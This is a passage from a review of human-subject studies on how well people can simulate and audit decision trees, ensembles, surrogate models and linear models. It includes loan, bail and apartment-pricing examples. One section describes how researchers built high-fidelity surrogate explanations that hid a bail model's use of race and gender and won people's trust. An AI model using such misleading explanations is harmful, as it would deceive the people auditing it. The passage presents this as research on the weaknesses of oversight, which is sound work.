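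Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, in random order. The models had two, three or five input features. For the tree, participants followed a diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in the worksheet described earlier, with calculations such as −218 × 0.2 and −220 × −0.09. The network required a series of such calculations. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result to the next layer.

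After giving the model's answer for one input, participants saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the model's new answer. The table shows how many of the 930 were correct. Because every answer was yes or no and the researchers had balanced the cases, guessing would produce about 465 correct answers in each of the first two columns.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
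|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or the network on every measure. Their scores with logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on the original input, but were higher with logistic regression on the changed one. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks. Trees and logistic regression meet this definition, but the network does not, because people's scores with it on changed inputs were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

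That last result depends on a strict correction. The researchers considered 28 statistical tests and multiplied every p-value by 28 to avoid mistaking a chance result for a real one. The corrected p-value for the network is 0.78, so the uncorrected one was about 0.03. People may have been slightly able to predict the network's response to a change, but 54% accuracy would be of little use.

Although logistic regression passed, its score of 64% suggests that only about 27% of people worked out the answer. This rough estimate assumes that everyone else guessed and that half of them were right by luck. The same method gives 54% for trees and 20% for the network. Researchers often describe a weighted sum of a few features as transparent, but on this estimate most people could not calculate one even with a worksheet.

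The worksheet may have made logistic regression look harder than it is. Its last step was to calculate 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so this calculation was unnecessary. People might have made fewer mistakes if the worksheet had left it out. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some people who tried hard did not understand the logistic regression and network tasks.

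In Slack's study, changing the input made almost no difference to accuracy with trees, unlike in the rule-set experiments and Piltaver's explain task. Slack's participants knew the change and only had to trace the path again, whereas Piltaver's had to work out what change was needed. With a network, changing one input can alter every later sum, and participants had no blank boxes for redoing them.

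Participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original for all three models. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that they reasoned about the change instead of running the whole model again. That is plausible for trees, where a person can look for the fork where the two paths split. For the network, people answered quickly but scored near chance, which could equally mean that they gave up and guessed.

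### What an operation count measures

Slack and colleagues wanted one measure of difficulty that would work for any type of model, so they counted the operations each model performed when run as a computer program. Before the experiment, they registered the predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rose.

Their example is a tree with two features, *a* and *b*. The input *a* = −80, *b* = 200 reaches a leaf at depth 5 and takes 17 operations. The input *a* = −64, *b* = 115 reaches a leaf at depth 10 and takes 32. At each fork the program looks up a value, checks whether it has arrived at a leaf and compares the value with a threshold. That makes three operations per fork, and both totals include two more, so a path of depth *d* takes

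3*d* + 2 operations.

The example also shows that a tree with few features can have long paths. A standard tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate a rule that combines two of them. For applicants who have never paid late, the lender's weighted sum approves anyone whose income in thousands is at least as large as their debt share in percent. A tree would have to approximate this sloping line with a staircase of separate tests on income and debt, and a closer approximation needs more tests.

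Participants took longer as the operation count rose, as predicted. Simulating the network took noticeably longer than simulating the other two models, and in some cases more than 30 minutes. The researchers had already dropped a plan to include ten-feature models because pilot participants took too long.

For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the operation count rose. Logistic regression and the network showed no clear trend, possibly because their counts varied less. The counts for these two models did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. The count therefore predicts mistakes better within trees than across model types.

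Because participants consistently failed with the largest networks, Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. They leave this as a question for further work, since they tested no tree or logistic regression of that length. The figure is also hard to apply to other models, because the number of operations doesn't reliably reflect how much work a person does. The loan applicant's path of three tests counts as 11 operations, although a person makes only three comparisons and can see at a glance where the path ends. By the same formula, a tree would need a path of 33 forks to pass 100. Multiplying two awkward decimals counts as one operation, but takes most people far longer than checking whether one number exceeds another.

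### How slips add up

Even a 1% chance of a slip at each step adds up over a long procedure, as in the earlier example. At 2%, which is again an illustrative figure and not a measured one, the chance of completing *n* steps without a slip is

0.98ⁿ,

which is 90% for 5 steps and 67% for 20. At 100 steps it is 13%.

A slip does not always lead to a wrong answer. Someone who takes the wrong branch may still reach a leaf with the right output, and an error in a sum changes the answer only if it moves the total across the threshold. If half of the attempts with a slip still ended in the right yes-or-no answer, people would score 83% on a 20-step calculation. Scoring only the final answer therefore makes people seem more reliable than they are. The hidden slips would matter if the person had to explain the decision to the applicant.

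Piltaver and colleagues concluded that mistakes in the classify task were random errors unrelated to the difficulty of the question. But if people slip at 1% of forks, which roughly fits the high scores, one more fork would add fewer than one wrong answer among 69 people. A survey of that size could easily miss such an effect, so it is weak evidence that depth is harmless on longer paths.

Slack's participants made many more mistakes. On the rough estimate above, 54% of them worked out the tree's answer. If every path had ten forks, that would mean an error rate of about 6% per fork, three times the rate in the illustration. Shorter paths would imply a higher rate. Some participants must have failed because they misunderstood the task, which affects short paths as much as long ones. The two groups also differed in training, and Piltaver's participants had to pass a practice question before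 each task. The results suggest that trained people can trace a path of up to seven familiar tests with few errors, but that the same can't be expected of the general public working with unlabelled numbers.

### Knowing the whole tree

Tracing one path is enough to reproduce one decision. Suppose instead that a regulator asks whether the lender ever refuses people who earn more than $100,000. A reader of the loan tree has to check both of the leaves that say "refuse", and will find that it does, if they have three or more late payments. In a larger tree there may be many such leaves, because each new level can double their number:

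| Tests on the path | Chance of no slip (2% per test) | Most leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 8 |
| 5 | 90% | 32 |
| 10 | 82% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 67% | 1,048,576 |

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) repeats Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction. In a tree, the number of leaves is the number of separate rules, and the depth is the most conditions anyone has to check for one case. Real trees have fewer leaves than the maximum for their depth because many branches stop early.

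People's opinions of a tree seem to follow the number of rules it contains, one per leaf. When Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy 11 whole trees were to comprehend, the ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Shown two trees with nine leaves each, one with two levels and one with four, participants on average had almost no preference. If an organisation asks its staff whether a tree is understandable, their answers will therefore reflect its overall size and may reveal little about how quickly they can check a case.

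Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers look for substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied models that choose actions in games and control tasks. They rewrote each model as a program consisting of a plain list of calculations. They used the time a computer took to make one decision as a proxy for the work of following that decision, and the program's length as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. This method can compare thousands of models, but it has the same weakness as an operation count, because calculations that are quick for a computer can be slow for a person.

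*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of explaining a decision tree or a logistic regression. For each of several questions about the model, 200 people saw one of four kinds of explanation. They understood the model's architecture less well than a chart of which features mattered most or a picture of the boundary between the two outputs. But the charts and pictures more often led them to conclude things that the explanation had not shown, and those who did so were overconfident, so showing the architecture had an advantage for oversight.

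A bigger tree can also be more informative. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, used trees of different depths to explain a black box to people who were learning to do the same task. Deeper trees made the black box's performance more interpretable to participants and increased their trust in it. The trees only approximated the black box, and a deeper tree can do so more closely. Cutting a tree's depth to make it readable may therefore make it easier to trace but leave people with a poorer idea of how the black box works.

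### Shallow trees in recent work

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly builds on these measurements without repeating them. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, cite the animal survey as a reason to limit the depth of a tree. The survey supports this only indirectly. Overall depth made little difference once the number of leaves was fixed, but a depth limit caps the longest path and the number of leaves, which did matter.

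Across 24 datasets, the ordinary trees that their method produced, with one threshold at each fork, classified 83.6% of the training cases correctly with three levels and 92.3% with six. Part of that gain may come from fitting quirks of the training data, so the gain on new cases could be smaller, but an organisation that insists on three levels may still lose some accuracy on them.

Allowing more complicated tests can shorten paths. Upadhya and Cohen let a single fork use up to three thresholds on the same feature, so a lender's tree could test whether income is between $20,000 and $50,000 or above $90,000. With six levels, this raised accuracy on the training cases from 92.3% to 92.7%. The path has the same number of forks, but a reader may need three comparisons at each. The study did not time people using such trees. Readers had trouble with newly defined concepts in rule sets, which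 is a reason to time them on these forks before counting each as one step.

Some methods keep the trees small. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) uses trees to group people by what they could do to get a better decision. The trees have three levels by default, which gives at most eight groups.

A person can trace a tree's path correctly and learn little from it, as an experiment from November 2026 illustrates. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained a tree to imitate a neural network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They asked 50 people to work out the tree's move in four situations and to rate their trust in it. The tree's tests use 16 numbers that another network extracts from the screen. One path checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends at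 "action 7". The experiment did not vary depth, so it does not show how people would cope with a larger tree.

Anyone who can compare decimals can follow that path. But the features have no known meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether the move is a response to a ghost, a pellet or something irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Participants in the animal survey strongly preferred trees with meaningful names to the same trees with meaningless ones.

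Qian and colleagues also based their questions on a printed tree that they had cut to three levels for readability, while their reported scores for the tree's play and its agreement with the network come from the full tree. At the leaf in the example, the network had chosen action 7 in 99.7% of the recorded situations, so the cut does little harm there. At a leaf with a more even mixture of actions, a person could trace the printed tree correctly and still predict a different move from the full tree's.

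## Ensembles: many trees at once, and the single tree extracted to explain them

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. To work out the forest's output, a person has to follow one path through every tree, write down each answer and count the votes. In a boosted ensemble, each tree gives a number, and the person has to add the numbers and compare the total with a threshold.

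The table estimates the work for one applicant if every path in the lender's trees has six tests. The times are based on the average of 18 seconds people took to classify an animal in Piltaver's survey, and the last column assumes a 1% chance of a mistake at each comparison.

| Trees | Comparisons | Time | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 seconds | 94% |
| 10 | 60 | 3 minutes | 55% |
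| 100 | 600 | 30 minutes | 0.2% |

The times are probably too low because many paths in the survey had fewer than six tests and the participants had studied data mining. By Slack's operation count, five such trees reach the 100 operations at which people may start to struggle.

Voting protects against some tracing errors when the majority is large, but the result is unreliable when the vote is close. Someone who traces 100 trees at this error rate will get about six wrong, which is too few to overturn a majority of 80 to 20 but can overturn one of 52 to 48. To predict the effect of changing a fact, they have to retrace every tree that tests it.

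### Why readable trees can make an unreadable forest

The three-tree loan ensemble from the first section is small enough to show the problem. Suppose an applicant earns $80,000, has one late payment and spends 45% of income on debts. Tree B votes to approve because the applicant earns at least $50,000, but the ensemble refuses the loan because tree A votes against it over the debts and tree C over the late payment.

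The ensemble refuses everyone who has a late payment and debts above 40%, whatever they earn. None of the trees contains that rule. Tree A has no test for a single late payment and tree C has no test for debts, so a reader can find the rule only by combining a path from each. Tree B's rule about approving people who earn $50,000 does not hold for the ensemble.

One path through a decision tree determines that tree's prediction, but in an ensemble that prediction is only one vote. A reader who wants to know how the whole model treats a type of applicant may have to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. A full tree with six levels of splits has 64 leaves, so three such trees have 64³ = 262,144 combinations and ten have more than 10¹⁸. Many combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but the reader has to work out which.

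Ensembles are also hard for computers to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier results by Ordyniak and colleagues on how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation. One kind is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to give a different output. A computer can find this number quickly for a single tree, but for an ensemble the problem is NP-complete even if every tree is tiny, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Fixing the number of trees helps, because the computing time then grows roughly as *mᵏ*, where *m* is the number of leaves per tree and *k* is the number of trees.

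Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones for computing explanations. This may not hold for human readers, who take longer to follow deeper paths.

### The missing experiment on ensemble size

No published experiment seems to have measured how well people simulate an ensemble as the number of trees or the way they vote changes. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) reviewed 59 papers that proposed ways to interpret random forests. Only eight reported experiments with users, and these tested the proposed explanations, not people's ability to work through the forest.

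Much of what people say about ensemble size is therefore extrapolated from single trees. We can safely conclude that a clerk can't check 100 trees by hand for every applicant. But nobody has measured whether difficulty rises in proportion to the number of trees, at what number people give up, or whether adding scores is harder than counting votes, so a claim that people can manage five trees but not ten would be a guess. Haddouchi and Berrado also warn that a forest cut down to a few of its trees is generally still a black box, depending on how many trees remain and how deep they are.

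The closest experiment tested how people use the trees' votes. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people made 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. After giving a first answer, they saw the outputs of one, three or five trees from a random forest, presented as separate AI advisers. Each tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases. Each output came with a short explanation, written by a language model, of the three facts that mattered most to it, but participants never saw the trees' tests.

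Three trees helped more than one on the income task (average accuracy 73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (median 68% against 64%). The number of trees made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five trees were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the trees could also mislead people. In the income task with three trees, participants who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong majority kept their answer 60% of the time when the trees split two to one, but only 21% when all three agreed. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Some of the gap may come from differences between the cases, since the researchers did not randomize which cases the trees agreed on.

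With more trees, unanimity becomes rare. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how often a panel of independent advisers looks divided. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the chance that at most one of them is wrong is

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39.

A user would therefore see at least two dissenting votes 61% of the time, even though the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. Some dissent is normal, but the majority is less likely to be right when more advisers dissent. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall and 85% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Trees in a forest learn from overlapping data and tend to share mistakes, so their majority is less reliable than this calculation suggests. Sasahara and colleagues leave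 users' reactions to larger panels for future experiments.

### Extracting one tree from the forest

The usual remedy is to give people something else to read. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. For the lender, the procedure would be:

1. Collect a large number of inputs, such as past loan applications, and ignore whether the applicants repaid.
2. Run the forest on each application and record its output as the label.
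3. Fit a small decision tree to these labels.
4. Run the forest and the small tree on applications that played no part in the fitting, and count how often they agree.

The result of the last step is the fidelity:

fidelity = inputs on which the two outputs match ÷ all inputs tested.

Fidelity is not accuracy. A perfect copy of a bad forest has a fidelity of 100%.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a single tree from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. They had only 404 patients for fitting, and repeated splits soon leave almost no patients at each fork. Their program therefore generates artificial patients who resemble the real ones and meet the conditions on the path so far. It runs the forest on them and picks the test that best separates high-risk from low-risk outputs.

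Even so, repeated runs on the same forest gave different trees. On average, 52% of the forks matched between two runs when the program used 2,000 artificial patients at each fork, and 67% matched when it used 20,000. Two overseers could therefore receive noticeably different explanations of the same forest.

The researchers then tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each answered questions about a tree with 31 nodes (forks and leaves) and an ordered rule list, both extracted from the forest. For example, they had to say whether otherwise healthy patients over a certain age counted as high risk, and which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. Students did significantly better with the tree, although it was much larger. The widest reported gap was on a question that required identifying which parts of the model mattered for patients on arthritis medication.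 With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with the list.

These scores measure how well people read the surrogate. For four of the five questions, Bastani and colleagues could also check whether the answer that was correct for the surrogate held for the forest. All four of the tree's answers did, but only three of the rule list's did, so a student who read the list perfectly would still have come away with a false belief about the forest.

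Two smaller tests also do not show that people could predict what the original model would do where the surrogate differed from it. Nine people using *RuleMatrix* (2018), which displays a surrogate as a grid of rules, answered most questions about a list of 20 rules correctly, but slowed down when they had to compare several rules. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), most of the 24 student volunteers answered every question correctly.

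A surrogate can still help people find a fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree gave a low risk to those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes, while those with no diagnoses might not have known they were at risk. The researchers confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. A hospital that followed the forest's predictions could have withdrawn preventive care from people who still needed it. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, finding the problem took medical knowledge as well as a readable model.

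### What 95% fidelity can leave out

Suppose the lender uses a forest of 100 trees, and its surrogate is the three-test loan tree from the first section. The two agree on 9,500 of 10,000 applications, so the fidelity is 95%. The forest makes 400 mistakes, and 280 of them involve applicants with no debts. In the lender's old records, a zero for debt often meant that nobody had filled in the box, and many of those borrowers defaulted. The forest therefore refuses everyone with a zero, while the surrogate approves them because zero is below 40% and none of them has three late payments.

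| Applications | Number | Forest's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and surrogate agree | 9,500 | 120 |
| They disagree, applicant has no debts | 300 | 280 |
| They disagree, other applicants | 200 | 0 |

An auditor who reads the surrogate will find a sensible policy on debts, because the surrogate does not have the forest's fault. The surrogate reproduces only 120 of the forest's 400 mistakes, so its fidelity on the cases that matter most to an overseer is 30%. A better method of fitting the surrogate might not help, because a test for zero debts would affect only 3% of applications, and a tree with three levels has room for few tests.

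Spot checks may miss the problem too. If the auditor compares the two models on 20 random applications, the chance that none comes from an applicant without debts is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. With 100 applications, it falls to 5%. The auditor would find more mistakes by checking cases where the models disagree, since the forest is wrong in 56% of them, compared with 1.3% of the cases where they agree. Real disagreements may be less useful than those in this invented example, because many could come from the surrogate's crudeness.

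Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, similarly object that summarising a forest with one tree can hide rare but meaningful paths. Their system groups similar trees and displays each group. Two experts tried it and could identify the important features and the class that the forest got wrong most often. Both were unsure whether they had found enough to explain the mistakes, and one could not judge how well the groups represented the forest. Two people are too few to show whether the groups work better than a single surrogate tree.

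### When the surrogate gives the wrong reasons

A high-fidelity explanation can still mislead, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used this to make people trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, written as if-then rules so that some participants could read the model itself.

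They also made three surrogates. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate using none of those four | 97.3% | 70% |
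| Surrogate using jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The effect occurred despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The trick works because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity does not prevent it, using two features that always have the same value. If the model tests one and the surrogate tests the other, their outputs never differ. In the lender's case, suppose the forest refuses foreign applicants, and every foreign applicant in the data has lived at their address for less than two years, while everyone else has lived at theirs for longer. A surrogate could then give the rule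 "refuse if less than two years at current address" and agree with the forest on every applicant in the data. The two would differ only on applicants unlike any in the data, such as a foreign applicant who has lived at the same address for years or a local one who has just moved.

The bail model was a rule set, not an ensemble, but the researchers built the surrogates from its outputs alone, so the same method could work on a forest. They also let six other students explore the model interactively, for example by asking for separate explanations for defendants of different races, and only one would have deployed it. The group is tiny, but its answers were much closer to those of the students who had read the real rules.

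## Showing a model's coefficients: better prediction, missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found in four experiments with 3,800 people that those who saw a model's coefficients could predict its outputs well, but didn't follow the good outputs or correct the bad ones as well as one might expect. One might expect better because people reading the model's own coefficients can't be misled by a surrogate, and a weighted sum of two features is about as simple as a useful model can be.

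### Pricing apartments with two features or eight

Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. A linear regression model supplied a predicted price. The two-feature version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

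The eight-feature version kept these numbers and added terms for the other six facts. With one exception among the test cases, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Groups therefore saw the same apartments and, apart from that case, the same predictions. They differed only in whether the model appeared to use two features or eight and whether its coefficients were visible. In some experiments, another group worked without a model.

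The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and then the actual price for each. They then guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data.

There are three measures for each apartment. Simulation error is the gap between a person's guess of the model's prediction and the actual prediction. Deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own estimate of the price, though the first section used the word for simulation error. Prediction error is the gap between the person's estimate and the actual sale price. If someone guesses that the model will predict $900,000, sees that it predicts $1 million, and then estimates $1.2 million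 for an apartment that sold for $1.3 million, the simulation error is $100,000, the deviation is $200,000 and the prediction error is $100,000.

These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

| What people saw | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
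| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People simulated the open two-feature model best, as the researchers had predicted. But many of them can't have done the sum correctly, because rounding would have put a correct answer at most $50,000 off, and the average error was more than twice that. People who saw eight coefficients had the largest simulation errors, larger even than those of people who saw no coefficients and had only the practice examples to go by. The researchers had not predicted this, but it happened again in their second experiment.

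People with the open two-feature model simulated it better than people with the eight-feature black box simulated theirs, but they did not follow it significantly more closely. The model's error on these ten apartments averaged roughly $170,000, so everybody would have done better by copying its predictions. People with the open two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than the other group, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference did not recur in the second experiment.

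### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments were unusual, and the researchers chose them because the model overprices them. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The model therefore adds $700,000 for two bathrooms that take up space a buyer would probably prefer to use for something else. Nobody needs to know how the model works to doubt that price, but someone who can see $350,000 next to "bathrooms" can also see where the mistake comes from.

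People who saw the coefficients nevertheless corrected the model's price less. They estimated about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for people who saw only the prediction. The apartment was invented and has no sale price, so the experiment can't measure how wrong either figure is. The researchers are confident that the model's price is far too high, which makes the lower estimates better.

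The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It was the one apartment for which the two models made different predictions, $1.2 million with two features and $1.1 million with eight. It had sold for $649,000. People without a model made better estimates than people with one, and among those with a model, people who saw the coefficients were further from the sale price. Average deviation from the model's prediction did not differ significantly between the groups, but this measure ignores direction. It treats an estimate $100,000 above the prediction the same as one $100,000 below it, although only the lower estimate corrects the model's error.

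The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, which brought them close to the American median, in case New York prices had confused participants. Again, people simulated the open two-feature model best, followed it no more closely than the others, and corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see coefficients.

### What happened when people looked at the apartment first

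The third experiment used a different measure of how far people follow a model. Somebody whose estimate ends up near the model's prediction may have changed their mind, or may have thought so all along. Weight of advice separates the two:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A person who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its prediction.

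The 999 people in the analysis gave first estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw any model. The researchers chose this order after a small trial in which people saw the model between apartments. Those with the open two-feature model began to make first estimates close to its predictions, apparently because they had learned the coefficients and were applying them themselves. In the main experiment, weight of advice averaged 0.64 for the open two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, but the difference was not significant. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

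This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the unusual prices about as well as people who did not. In a preprint of the same work, the researchers also wrote that people who saw coefficients corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Those were separate groups doing somewhat different tasks, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

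Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the change. One is that a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the apartment, so they miss its unusual number of bathrooms. Giving a first estimate makes them look at the apartment before the coefficients appear. The researchers call this distraction information overload, by which they mean crowding on the screen, not the limits on working memory discussed in the first section.

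The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those shown the two coefficients guessed more accurately, which meant a higher number for an apartment that the model overpriced. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. If this explanation is right, people corrected the model less partly because they could simulate it better.

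The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and tested the effect of a warning. Its 800 participants all had the two-feature model, with its coefficients visible or hidden. Half of them also saw a message that pointed out the unusual apartments as possible outliers. A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. These were the average estimates:

| What people saw | 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) |
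|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| No coefficients, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients and warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Warning only | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who did not, by about $110,000 less per apartment. They had not guessed the model's prediction beforehand, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to about $50,000 for the smaller one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning also improved the estimates of people who did not see the coefficients.

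### How much weight the apartment results can bear

The harm from visible coefficients appeared in three separate groups of participants, and a warning largely removed it. That is better support than most findings in this field have. But all the evidence comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented, and all three involve the same fault in the model, its price for a bathroom. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an estate agent would probably notice a third bathroom whether or not the coefficients were shown.

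The overload explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers proposed it after seeing the results of three experiments, and they did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. A visible formula might also make a bad price seem justified. Seeing three bathrooms at $350,000 each gives people a reason to accept $1.5 million, which a black box does not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had noted that people might follow a model more closely if they understood it better. A warning would also make a bad price seem less justified, so the fourth experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

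Warnings can help only with mistakes on apartments that look unusual. One of the ordinary test apartments had three bedrooms and two bathrooms in 1,530 square feet. It sold for $2.53 million, and the two-feature model's prediction was $560,000 too low, a slightly larger error in dollars than the one on the real apartment with an odd layout. A program that looks for strange combinations of features would not have flagged this apartment.

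The coefficients did help the researchers find the fault. They saw that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments it would get wrong. They had time to study the model as a whole, whereas participants had to price one apartment after another. The researchers suggest keeping a model's workings hidden until the user asks for them.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) independently tested how far the results extend. It also used house prices and Mechanical Turk, but set a different task. Its 796 participants saw bar charts of the most important features in two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and chose which model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los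 Angeles, and tested both in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Each participant made ten choices, using charts that showed 1 to 19 features.

The number of features had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. This doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, where people had to work out what one model would predict rather than choose between models. It is also weak evidence that length is harmless, because the charts hardly helped at any length. People who saw charts of random numbers chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 51% and 54% for people who saw the real coefficients of two kinds of linear model. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some participants picked whichever model had the smaller error on the example they were shown. If people were not using the charts, adding bars could not make much difference.

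### How people take shortcuts through a weighted sum

More recent work helps explain why people's guesses are so rough even when they can see every coefficient. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting an AI system's output. The students had either the weights of a linear model or a small decision tree to help them. Both models imitated the system and used six features.

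Some students with the weights multiplied only the features that seemed to matter most, then judged whether the total was above or below zero. Others skipped the multiplication and remembered only which way each feature pushed the answer. One said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" when the total was close to zero.

For the lender's weighted sum, either shortcut gives the right decision on an applicant with an income of $90,000 and debts of 20%, because the score of 70 is far from the threshold. The applicant with an income of $36,000 and debts of 38% scores −2, so a rough estimate could fall on either side of the threshold. A small change in the facts can change the decision for applicants like this, so a clerk who uses shortcuts will be least reliable when someone asks what would have led to approval.

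Some students who could see the weights calculated a change that would reverse the output. They chose a feature with a large weight and divided the total by that weight. One student had to remove 290 points, and height had a weight of 90, so the student worked out that height had to fall by a little over 3. Students who couldn't see the weights couldn't do this calculation, and some repeated a change that had worked on an earlier case.

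In the main study, 340 people used the weights, the tree or both to predict outputs and to find changes. They did worse at finding changes, as in several earlier experiments. Neither format was better overall. The weights helped more with a model of wine quality, in which most features affect the output steadily in one direction, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where the pattern is less regular. In Slack's experiment, people did much better with trees than with a weighted sum. The newer results suggest that the difference depends partly on the data, and perhaps on whether people must calculate exactly or can estimate.

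### A linear model with a weight for every word

A linear model of text can have a coefficient for every word in its vocabulary, which is too many to add up by eye. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied such a model in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. It labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake and is right for 87.8% of them, while people are right for about 60%. Half of the reviews in the data were fake, so guessing would be right for about 50%.

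Participants read a review and guessed the model's label. They then edited the review to make the model less confident in that label, without changing its description of the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" and watch the model's confidence change. During training, one group also saw the words highlighted according to their coefficients, but only after guessing. Every third review was a test with no highlights.

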